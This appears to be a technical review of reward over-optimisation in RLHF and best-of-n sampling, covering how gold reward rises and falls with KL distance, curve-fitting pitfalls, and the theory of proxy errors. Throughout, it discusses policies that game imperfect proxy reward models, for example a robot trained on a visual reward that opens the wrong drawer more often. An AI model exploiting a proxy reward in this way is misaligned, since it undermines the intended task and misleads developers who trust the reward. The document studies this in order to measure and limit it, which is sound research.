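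Such a tie is unsurprising given the noise. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. If the true gain followed the logarithmic formula exactly, peaked at 20 points and were measured out to twice the peak distance, the best-fitting quadratic in d would have a root-mean-square error of only 1.9 points (own calculation, for evenly spaced distances). Seven final policies per method and model size are too few to detect such a small misfit reliably. Rafailov and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, reported no error bars and did not test the fit on held-out points. Their results support the claim that true reward rises and then falls with distance, but they do not establish how steeply it falls, and the two formulas differ most on that steepness.

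The fit also depends on the starting level, because win rates do not start at zero. Rafailov and colleagues write the formula without a constant term and do not say whether they first subtracted the reference policy's win rate.

The omission matters because a formula that must equal zero at zero distance can produce a false peak. Suppose optimisation has no effect and the win rate is 40% at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Fitting the logarithmic formula to these raw win rates gives 32%, 42%, 45%, 42% and 36%, with a false peak near 3. A quadratic in d without a constant also gives a false peak. If the study's quadratics did have a constant, they had three coefficients and the logarithmic formula had two, so the comparison was uneven.

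An easy remedy is either to subtract the reference policy's win rate against the same opponent or to fit the starting level as an extra coefficient in every formula being compared.

### Fitting a curve and checking the fit

Measurements should extend well past the peak, preferably to about one and a half times the peak distance. If they stop earlier, the fit can look excellent and still put the peak in the wrong place. The next table shows calculated results for fitting the quadratic formula to evenly spaced, noise-free points from a true curve that is logarithmic and peaks at a distance of 1. R² is the share of the variation in gold reward that the fit accounts for.

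| Largest distance measured | Fitted peak location (true value 1.00) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.79 |

The fit with the highest R² gives the worst estimate of the peak. When the data end at half the distance to the true peak, the quadratic places the peak at the edge of the data, so a fitted peak close to the last measured point is suspect.

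A high R² on its own is therefore weak evidence for a formula. Aouad and colleagues report R² values of 97% to 99% for their formula, which relates gold reward to the amount of preference data and the KL allowed. Their comparison with rival formulas is more informative. Their formula fitted significantly better than ones in which gold reward grows linearly or with the square root of the amount of data.

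Researchers should set aside the points at the largest distances, perhaps the last fifth, and not look at them until they have chosen a formula. For best-of-n, the held-out points should ideally come from new prompts, because neighbouring points from the same pool of responses share most of their errors. A formula that has fitted the noise in one point can therefore appear to predict the next.

Each formula is a sum of two known functions of distance, either d and d² or d and d log d, each multiplied by a coefficient. Ordinary linear regression without a constant can therefore find alpha and beta, provided that the gold reward is measured relative to the reference policy's. The logarithmic formula is doubtful near the origin, so its fit is worth repeating without the smallest distances to see whether the coefficients change much.

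Dividing each gold reward by its distance d gives a quick visual check. The results should lie on a straight line when plotted against d if the quadratic formula is right, or against log d if the logarithmic formula is right. The division magnifies noise at small distances, so the regression should use the original rewards.

The candidate formulas should include at least the two published ones, a straight line, and a curve that rises and then levels off. The power law is also useful if there are enough points to estimate gamma. All of them need the same treatment of the starting level, and the fairest way to compare them is by their error on the held-out points.

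The residuals, the measured rewards minus the fitted ones, help show what is wrong with a poor fit. If the formula is adequate, they scatter around zero without a trend. A long run of positive or negative residuals suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Such a run is weaker evidence of this for best-of-n points, because their shared errors can produce runs by chance.

A bootstrap shows how much the coefficients depend on the particular prompts. Each repetition draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then recomputes the whole curve and refits it. Each drawn prompt must keep its results at every distance, to preserve the errors that are shared across distances. The spread of alpha and beta over about a thousand repetitions indicates their uncertainty.

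Resampling prompts measures only the uncertainty in the curve from one training run. Training the same proxy again with a different random seed might give a different curve, so the bootstrap should also resample training runs. *CriticHack* resamples both training runs and evaluation seeds in its robot experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses four training seeds for each proxy reward model, which is enough to reveal a large spread but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

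The alpha and beta from each repetition should stay paired because their errors are correlated. In the quadratic formula, with evenly spaced points of equal precision, the correlation is 0.97 (own calculation), so an overestimate of alpha usually comes with an overestimate of beta. Treating the two as independent would give the wrong uncertainty for anything calculated from both, including the peak.

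### Curves with other shapes

When alpha and beta are positive, both formulas rise to a single peak and then fall without limit. Real gold curves don't have to do this. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities for methods such as best-of-n: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate fall. A plateau and an abrupt drop are also possible. The signs of a poor fit depend on the shape:

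| True shape | Signs in a fit of the standard formulas |
|---|---|
| Steady rise | Beta near zero, or a fitted peak near or beyond the last point; held-out rewards above the curve |
| Rise, then plateau | Positive residuals at the bend and at the far end, with negative ones between |
| Abrupt drop | Large positive residuals just before the drop and large negative ones just after |
| Immediate fall | Alpha zero or negative in the quadratic formula; a peak before the first measured point in the logarithmic one |
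| Fall, then recovery | Positive residuals that grow towards the far end |

A curve that keeps rising is easy to mistake for the early part of one that peaks and then falls. If its gains shrink with distance, both formulas can fit it with a positive beta and predict a peak that doesn't exist. The residuals within the measured range may not reveal this error, so the held-out points are the main safeguard.

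The gold reward can rise steadily even when training causes harm that it doesn't measure. *CriticHack* trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a visual reward model as the proxy. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. These are before-and-after comparisons rather than curves, but a gold curve based only on success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

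Plateaus have some theoretical support. In the simplified model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the best achievable reward grows with the square root of KL until it reaches a limit set by the amount of preference data, and then stays roughly level. Fitting a formula that rises and then falls to such a curve exaggerates the danger of further optimisation. Suppose that gold reward rises in a straight line to 1.00 at a distance of 1 and stays there. A quadratic fitted to evenly spaced points up to a distance of 2 predicts a reward of 0.19 at a distance of 3. A developer who trusted that prediction might stop optimising too early or reject a usable proxy.

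An abrupt drop is more dangerous, because the points before it may show no sign of it. Gao and colleagues cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found phase transitions, or sudden changes in behaviour, in some reinforcement learning environments. Gao and colleagues also warn that their own trends may stop holding once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. If the change lies beyond the largest measured distance, residuals and bootstraps can't reveal it. The fitted curve is then reliable only for the range of distances and the kinds of policy that the experimenters tested.

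The legal model in *Better Call Reward* is a recent case of an immediate fall, at least over the measured range. Its accuracy fell as the logged KL rose from 0.00093 to 0.00725 nats (a distance of 0.03 to 0.09). The study has only three early checkpoints from a single run and fits no curve to them. Part of the fall may also come from the limit of 256 tokens per response. The proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, so some responses may have been cut off before they reached the required answer.

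The logarithmic formula is particularly misleading for data like these. Whenever beta is positive, the fitted curve rises at first, however slightly, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. A curve fitted to the legal model's results could therefore peak before the first checkpoint even if accuracy never rose.

A best-of-n curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true reward. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 + u − 2u^10 + u^100, where u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower on the proxy. The average true reward under best-of-n is 1.33 at n = 1, 1.35 at n = 2, 0.64 at n = 60 and 0.93 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.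 Without that condition, a developer can't assume that a measured decline will continue, or that a single measured peak is the only one.

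## Why true reward rises with the square root of KL and then falls

Gao and colleagues found their two formulas by trial and error. Theory explains the early rise well. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the average reward can grow no faster than the square root of KL, and efficient methods come close to that rate. The fall is harder to explain because it depends on how the proxy goes wrong.

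### The KL cost of a higher average

Suppose that the reference policy's responses to a prompt have normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and that optimisation moves the whole distribution up by δ without changing its spread. At a reward of r above the old average, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities is (2δr − δ²) / (2σ²). Under the optimised policy r averages δ, so

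KL = δ² / (2σ²), and the gain is δ = σ√(2 KL) = 1.41 σd.

With σ = 1, a gain of 1 requires a KL of 0.5 nats, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples the KL, so reward plotted against the square root of KL is a straight line.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce this same pure shift. The ideal policy weights each response by e^(reward / lambda). If rewards are normally distributed, this raises their mean by σ²/lambda and leaves their spread unchanged. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so none of the KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

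### A ceiling for every method

Aouad and colleagues prove, in their simplified model, that no policy can beat this rate. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the response:

average of f under the optimised policy ≤ KL + log(average of e^f under the reference policy)

Multiplying the reference probabilities by e^f and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a third policy. The KL divergence from the optimised policy to this third policy equals the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds.

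Now let f be t times the reward's distance above its reference average, for some positive number t. For a normal reward, the logarithm on the right is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL).

The argument holds whenever the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Rewards with this property are called sub-Gaussian, and their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound for this class and notes that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. For rewards with somewhat heavier, roughly exponential tails, the bound gains a term proportional to KL.

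Every bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half its range. An accuracy between 0 and 1 can therefore rise or fall by at most 0.71 times the distance. This casts doubt on the KL log of the legal model described earlier. Given the logged distances, accuracy at the first and last of its early checkpoints should differ by at most about 0.08, but the measured fall was about twice that. Sampling error might explain the excess, but it would also arise if the log recorded KL per token.

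Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution approaches √(2 log n) from below. The expected maximum is 1.03 at n = 4 and 3.24 at n = 1,000, while the ceilings at those distances are 1.13 and 3.44. Normally distributed proxy scores, plotted against the square root of KL, should therefore follow an almost straight line with a very slight upward bend. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n proxy scores bent slightly downwards instead, which suggests that they had lighter upper tails than a normal distribution.

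The ceiling also confirms that, if the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, the logarithmic formula must fail near the origin, as Gao and colleagues suspected. With the made-up coefficients used earlier (alpha 0.700, beta 0.333) and a gold standard deviation of 1, the formula exceeds the ceiling at every distance below 0.12.

### Alpha and the correlation between proxy and gold

Optimising the proxy raises the gold reward only to the extent that the two are correlated. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, raising the proxy score by one standard deviation raises the gold reward by ρ standard deviations on average. An ideal method raises the proxy by 1.41d standard deviations, so the gold reward rises by 1.41ρd if it has unit variance. Alpha would then be 1.41ρ and beta would be zero. A correlation of 0.6 gives an alpha of 0.85.

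This result is derived from the stated assumptions, and nobody has confirmed it by measurement. The correlation and variance here are among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n falls a few per cent short of the ideal, and reinforcement learning falls much further short. This interpretation of alpha applies only to the quadratic formula, where alpha is the initial slope. Even there, we can conclude at most from a measured alpha of 0.85 that the correlation is at least 0.6.

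If this reading were exact, alpha would give no information beyond accuracy. For jointly normal scores, accuracy, the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The two invented reward models with accuracies of 72% and 73% would therefore have correlations of 0.64 and 0.66, and alphas of 0.90 and 0.94.

### Why ordinary noise produces no fall

The simplest imperfect proxy is the gold reward plus random noise that is independent of it. Gao and colleagues prove a lemma for this case. If the gold reward has variance V and the noise has variance N, and both are normal, then responses with a given proxy score have an average gold reward of

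average gold + (proxy score − average proxy) × V / (V + N).

The formula is exact for normal noise and approximately right for small, bounded noise. When V and N are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score is real improvement and the rest is noise. The gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves must come from noise that violates these assumptions or from another kind of error.

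*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for policies trained with a KL penalty. Weakening the penalty raises the average gold reward without limit if the error is independent of the gold reward, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper bound.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough to dominate the selection. In a made-up example, gold rewards are standard normal and the proxy is exactly right for 99.9% of responses. For the other 0.1%, chosen without regard to quality, a glitch adds a huge and widely varying bonus. Best-of-n picks a glitched response whenever the sample contains one.

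| n | Optimisation distance | Chance of a glitched response | Average gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The curve rises, peaks and falls even though the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove a matching result for a simpler optimisation method, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the average gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

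Heavy tails also remove the ceiling on the average proxy score at a given KL. Suppose the probability of a score above x is x^(−3). Then only one response in a billion billion scores above a million. Raising the combined probability of these responses to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average score and uses only about 0.0003 nats. With normal scores and σ = 1, the same gain would require 50 nats. A KL penalty therefore can't prevent this kind of exploitation, though Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function can.

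If a proxy's errors are independent of quality, best-of-n cannot push the gold reward below its starting level, however heavy the errors' tails. A better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to get a high proxy score, so selecting on the proxy favours good responses or, at worst, ignores quality. The same reasoning applies to the ideal policy with a KL penalty. Both of Gao and colleagues' formulas eventually drop below zero, the starting level, so neither can describe independent errors at large distances. A best-of-n curve that falls clearly below zero is evidence that the proxy's errors depend on quality.

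The direct evidence so far is against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but Starling's scores for random token sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly, and found that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might differ, but think a dependence between error and quality more likely explains the fall that Gao and colleagues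 observed.

### Errors that depend on quality

A proxy can be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold rewards are standard normal. The proxy makes no errors on responses with gold rewards below −1 or above 1, but it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre responses in between. The average gold reward is 0.74 among responses with a proxy score above 1, but only 0.32 among those above 4 (own calculation), because nearly all of these are mediocre responses with large positive errors. At very high thresholds the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. The average therefore still levels off, whereas it could grow without limit if errors of this kind were independent of the gold reward.

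The errors may also grow as responses move away from the training data, which is Gao and colleagues' preferred explanation. A simple model of this produces the best-of-n formula exactly. Suppose that proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that responses with proxy score p have an average gold reward of ap − bp². The proxy is informative near the average but less so at higher scores. Ideal optimisation raises the average of p by 1.41d and the average of p² by 2d². The gold gain is then

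1.41a d − 2b d²,

so alpha is 1.41a and beta is 2b. Alpha still reflects the correlation among the reference policy's responses, and beta reflects how sharply the relation between gold and proxy bends.

The model also shows why ordinary tests can miss the problem. If gold reward peaks at 1.00 at a distance of 3, a is 0.47 and b is 0.056. Average gold reward then falls once the proxy score is more than 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, and about one reference response in 90,000 scores that high. A set of 100,000 pairs like Gao and colleagues' would contain about two such responses.

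More generally, the formulas follow from how the curve's slope changes:

- If the slope is alpha − 2 beta d, which falls linearly with distance, adding it up from zero gives d(alpha − beta d).
- If the slope is alpha − beta − beta log d, which falls with the logarithm of distance, adding it up gives d(alpha − beta log d).

When the proxy scores stay normally distributed with constant spread, the slope is 1.41 times the product of the current correlation between proxy and gold and the gold reward's current standard deviation. If that standard deviation also stays constant, the correlation falls by the same amount with each unit of distance in the quadratic case and with each doubling of distance in the logarithmic case. In both cases, the gold reward peaks where the correlation among the current policy's responses reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for soft best-of-n,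 which picks one of n responses at random, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. At its best setting, the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance.

Tasks with right and wrong answers give another route to a fall without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the proxy scores of right and wrong answers as two normal distributions. Accuracy first rises and then falls if right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. The largest n at which right answers still tend to win is roughly

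n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose that the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy ranks a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, and 72% of the time if they have a standard deviation of 1.4. These are the accuracies of the two reward models the developer had to choose between, but n* is 259 for the first and 23 for the second. The formula is only a rough guide and does not locate the peak. Comparing exact expected maximums, with half the answers right, puts the crossovers nearer 2,800 and 200 samples. By either calculation, the first proxy's crossover comes at more than ten times as many samples as the second's, although their accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

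Mroueh shows that if the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to KL, the gold gain is at most the square-root ceiling minus a multiple of KL. Written in terms of the distance d, this bound resembles alpha d − beta d². However, the growth of the overestimate is an assumption, and the KL in the subtracted term is that of a policy optimised for the gold reward, not the proxy. The result is also about reinforcement learning, for which Gao and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula instead. The bound makes a fall plausible, but neither fitted formula follows from it.

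### Alpha and beta as two kinds of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which divides Goodhart effects into four kinds. Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise in the proxy, as in the lemma. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between proxy and gold breaks down at unusual scores. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between alpha and the slope of the proxy score as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and think beta comes mostly from extremal Goodhart.

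How to interpret alpha depends on the scale of the proxy scores. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the raw proxy score rises twice as fast as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' rescaling of the proxy would roughly halve that rate and almost eliminate the gap between the slopes, although the proxy would be as noisy as before. The correlation between proxy and gold doesn't depend on scale and is a better measure of this noise.

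Alpha also mixes different causes. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. In their reinforcement learning runs, a single alpha fitted proxies of every size. If alpha measured noise, the largest proxies would be no less noisy than the smallest, which is hard to believe. The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, is deliberate manipulation of the proxy, which Gao and colleagues did not expect from their models.

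Beta has the opposite problem, because a change in the noise can affect it too. In the example of right and wrong answers, widening the spread of wrong answers' scores made the proxy slightly less accurate early on, and also made true reward start to fall much sooner. In an online discussion, one reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. A co-author replied that regressional Goodhart can be separated cleanly when the noise satisfies the lemma's assumptions, but agreed that the distinction is otherwise blurry.

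This reading leads to a testable prediction. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh feedback before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward rises by beta d log k. The part of the loss that alpha captures is unaffected. With the made-up coefficients above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at a distance of 3 from 1.00 to 2.39. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they note that the formula must fail when the rounds are very short.

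### How many times the curve can turn

Under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, a best-of-n curve changes direction at most once, but the counterexample in the previous section does so twice. The proof uses a standard result on how often an average can change sign. That result requires a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a narrower version of the claim. It assumes that average gold reward rises with the proxy percentile up to some point u* and falls beyond it. Drawing one more response shifts the selection towards higher percentiles, which brings a gain from the rising part of the relation and a loss from the falling part. As the number of responses n grows, the weight on percentiles above u* increases relative to the weight below it. So once the loss outweighs the gain, it does so for every larger n, and the curve has a single peak.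 If the relation falls strictly at the top percentiles, the peak comes at a finite n.

The KL formula for best-of-n increases with n, so the result also holds when the horizontal axis is distance. A similar argument covers the ideal policy with a KL penalty. An actual reinforcement learning run may not follow that policy's path, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its true reward will have a single peak.

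Averaging over prompts can break the condition. *Whether or Where?* gives an example in which gold reward peaks at a low proxy percentile for easy prompts and at a high one for hard prompts. Each group has a single peak, but their average can have several turning points, and a gold curve is also averaged over prompts. Researchers can check the condition by plotting average gold reward against proxy percentile for the responses they have already scored. The top percentiles matter most and contain the fewest responses, so they need the largest samples.

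### Why the two methods have different formulas

None of these results explains why the fall should be quadratic for best-of-n and logarithmic for reinforcement learning. In theory, the two methods should give almost the same curve. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n with a random number of samples, can match the proxy reward of the ideal penalised policy with at most 0.007 nats of extra KL. Aouad and colleagues' formula also fitted both best-of-n and their simulation of the ideal policy. The difference in Gao and colleagues' results is therefore probably because much of the KL in real training comes from changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy score.

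A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the gold reward really is quadratic in some "useful" distance, and that in reinforcement learning useful distance grows as d^0.7. Both curves below have a peak of 1.00 at d = 3:

| Distance (d) | Logarithmic formula | Quadratic in d^0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 6.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

No experiment has measured the exponent of 0.7, which is chosen to produce this match. But the two curves are so similar that ordinary noise would hide the difference, so a good fit of the logarithmic formula doesn't show that the proxy's agreement with the gold reward weakens logarithmically. Beta for reinforcement learning may partly measure how inefficiently the training method uses KL. If so, changing the training method could change beta even if the proxy stayed the same.

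## Turning the coefficients into scores for peak and decline

A developer comparing two proxies wants to know how much each can improve the policy, how far optimisation can go before it does harm, and how much harm results from going too far. Alpha and beta don't measure these directly, but some algebra converts them into a peak location, a peak height and a break-even distance. The formulas below are derived from the two fitted curves and are not published measurements.

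### Peak location, peak height and break-even distance

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is alpha − 2 beta d, so the peak is at d = alpha/(2 beta). Putting this distance into the formula gives a peak height of alpha²/(4 beta). The gold reward returns to its starting level when the bracket alpha − beta d reaches zero, so the break-even distance is alpha/beta.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the fitted curve d(alpha − beta log d) is alpha − beta − beta log d, which is zero when log d = alpha/beta − 1. At that distance the bracket equals beta, so the peak height is beta times the peak location. The bracket reaches zero when log d = alpha/beta, at a distance e (about 2.72) times that of the peak.

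| Score | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak location | alpha / (2 beta) | e^(alpha/beta − 1) |
| Peak height | alpha² / (4 beta) | beta × peak location |
| Break-even distance | alpha / beta | e^(alpha/beta) |
| Break-even distance ÷ peak location | 2 | 2.72 |

The best-of-n formulas hold only when both coefficients are positive, while those for reinforcement learning require only a positive beta. The KL at break-even is 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

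The peak's location is easy to confuse with its height. Gao and colleagues plot the maximum best-of-n gold scores that their formula predicts for proxies of different sizes, but the caption gives the maximum as alpha/(2 beta), which is the peak's location. The version published in 2023 has the same caption. This expression can't be the maximum score, because changing the unit of gold reward rescales the score but leaves alpha/(2 beta) unchanged. The height is the location multiplied by alpha/2, so the two are equal only if alpha is 2. The caption doesn't show whether the plotted values contain the same error, so it is safer to recompute the heights from alpha and beta before reusing them.

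### Every fitted curve has the same shape

Let u be the distance as a multiple of the peak location, so that u = 1 at the peak. In the best-of-n formula, alpha equals 2 beta times the peak location. Substituting this and dividing by the peak height gives

gold reward ÷ peak height = u(2 − u).

For reinforcement learning, alpha equals beta × (1 + log of the peak location), and the same steps give

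gold reward ÷ peak height = u(1 − log u).

Neither expression contains alpha or beta. All best-of-n curves are therefore one curve, stretched horizontally to put the peak at the right distance and vertically to give it the right height. The same is true of all the curves for reinforcement learning. The share of the peak gain that a developer loses by stopping in the wrong place depends only on u:

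| Stopping distance ÷ peak location | Loss, best-of-n | Loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 4% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 39% |
| 3.0 | 400% | 130% |

For any proxy, a fitted best-of-n curve has lost a quarter of its peak gain by one and a half times the peak distance. Two proxies with the same fitted peak height and location therefore have the same fitted decline, even if the measured gold reward falls sharply under one and barely changes under the other.

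Two coefficients can't supply three independent scores. Alpha and beta can be recovered from the height and location of the peak. For best-of-n, alpha is twice the height divided by the location, and beta is the height divided by the location squared. Any decline score calculated from the coefficients therefore adds no information beyond the height and location.

Adding a third coefficient, gamma, is one way to get an independent decline score. In the power law R(d) = d(alpha − beta d^gamma), which Gao and colleagues tried for reinforcement learning, the ratio of break-even distance to peak location is (1 + gamma)^(1/gamma). The ratio is 1.73 for gamma = 2, 2 for gamma = 1 and 2.25 for gamma = 0.5, and it tends to 2.72 as gamma approaches zero. Proxies with the same peak can then decline at different speeds.

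However, gamma also affects the shape of the rise. At half the peak distance, the curve has reached 69% of its peak height for gamma = 2, 75% for gamma = 1 and 79% for gamma = 0.5. If most of the data lie before the peak, the fitted gamma will mainly reflect the rise, and the estimated decline will follow from that value.

Measuring the decline directly avoids this problem. The experimenter takes several measurements around one and a half times the peak distance and divides their average by the peak height. This ratio should be about 0.75 under the quadratic formula and 0.89 under the logarithmic one. A clear departure from the value for the formula in use provides information that the coefficients don't contain.

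With best-of-n, this measurement is feasible only for proxies that peak early. The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples per prompt and reached a distance of 3.16, which is at least one and a half times the peak distance only if the proxy peaks before about 2.1. The same coverage for a peak at 2.5 would take about 3.5 million samples per prompt.

### Two proxies whose curves cross

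As a made-up example, suppose best-of-n experiments give alpha = 0.60 and beta = 0.12 for proxy A, and alpha = 0.80 and beta = 0.20 for proxy B. The sample counts come from the KL formula for best-of-n.

| Optimisation distance | Samples per prompt | Gold reward, A | Gold reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 147 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
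| 3.0 | 22,000 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 4.0 | 24 million | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 5.0 | 200 billion | 0.00 | −1.00 |

B starts more steeply and peaks at 0.80 at a distance of 2.0. A peaks at 0.75 at a distance of 2.5, where the two curves cross. B is the better choice for a developer who plans to draw 25 or 100 samples per prompt, and A is the better choice for one who plans to draw 20,000. Any single score that ranks the two proxies therefore depends on an assumption about how hard the developer will optimise.

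Such crossings also occur in real experiments. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of a language model that reasons before it judges, using either a judge trained for the task or an untrained one. They rated the policies on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 and the one with the untrained judge at 542. At training step 460, however, the first policy had fallen to 501, below the second, which was then at its peak.

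Ten steps earlier, the policy with the trained judge was still ahead, by 577 to 414. When scores swing this much between neighbouring snapshots, it is doubtful that the curves had crossed, and a comparison at a single late point can establish little. The horizontal axis is also training steps, so the two policies may have been at different optimisation distances.

### Comparing the candidate scores

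These are the scores of the two made-up proxies:

| Score | A | B | Better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| Peak location | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Break-even distance | 5.0 | 4.0 | A |
| Beta (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 | A |
| Drop from the peak to a distance of 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | A |
| Average gold reward from 0 to 2 | 0.44 | 0.53 | B |
| Average gold reward from 0 to 4 | 0.56 | 0.53 | A |

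The conflict arises because A and B differ in both coefficients. If two best-of-n proxies have the same alpha, the one with the smaller beta has a higher peak, a later peak and a later break-even point. The same holds for reinforcement learning if both peaks lie beyond a distance of 1. The choice of score matters most when true reward rises faster at first under one proxy but also falls faster later.

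Peak height is the true reward a developer would get by stopping optimisation at the best point. It is fairly easy to estimate because the curve is flat near its top. Aouad and colleagues estimate it without fitting a curve, by taking the highest average gold reward on a grid of sample sizes up to 8,192, which corresponds to a distance of 2.83. If a quadratic curve really peaked at 3.5, the highest reward on the grid would still be 96% of the peak height, but the estimated location of the peak would be 2.83, well short of the true one.

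The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If the true reward were constant over 47 snapshots with independent errors, the best snapshot would exceed it by about 2.2 standard errors on average, and the mean of the best five by about 1.7 (own calculation). A fitted peak is less biased because every point contributes to it. Raychev and colleagues report both the best snapshot and the mean of the best five, and the second is usually more stable. In one comparison between two kinds of judge, the 95% interval for the difference was 158 to 573 Elo points for the peak rating and 189 to 343 for the top-five average. Neither interval includes the variation between training runs.

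Peak location is most useful as a limit on optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a training method that uses a peak this way. The researchers trained policies several times without a KL penalty, plotted the results against a gold model's scores, and kept the most conservative stopping point they found. Their threshold is a proxy score rather than an optimisation distance, but the same caution makes sense for a distance, because under either formula stopping 20% short of the peak loses at most 4% of the peak gain, whereas going to twice the peak distance loses at least 39%.

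The location of the peak is an incomplete measure of a proxy's quality and needs to be read together with the peak's height. A proxy with an alpha of 0.03 and a beta of 0.003 peaks at a distance of 5, twice as far out as A, but its best gain is only 0.075.

Researchers can also locate a best-of-n peak without either formula. If u again stands for the share of reference responses that score lower on the proxy, the derivative of the best-of-n density n × u^(n − 1) with respect to n is the density multiplied by (1/n + log u). The peak is therefore at the n where the average of gold reward × (1/n + log u) over the selected responses changes from positive to negative. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition. It needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but slope estimates are noisy, and a curve with several turning points will satisfy the condition more than once.

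Break-even distance adds no information beyond the peak's location, because for a given formula it is always the same multiple of the peak distance. It is also the score that depends most on extrapolation. In the example, checking it would take 24 million samples per prompt for B and 200 billion for A. It also depends on the choice of formula. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in distance and the logarithmic formula fitted their win rates about equally well. Even if the two fits put the peak at the same distance, the logarithmic one would put break-even 36% further out.

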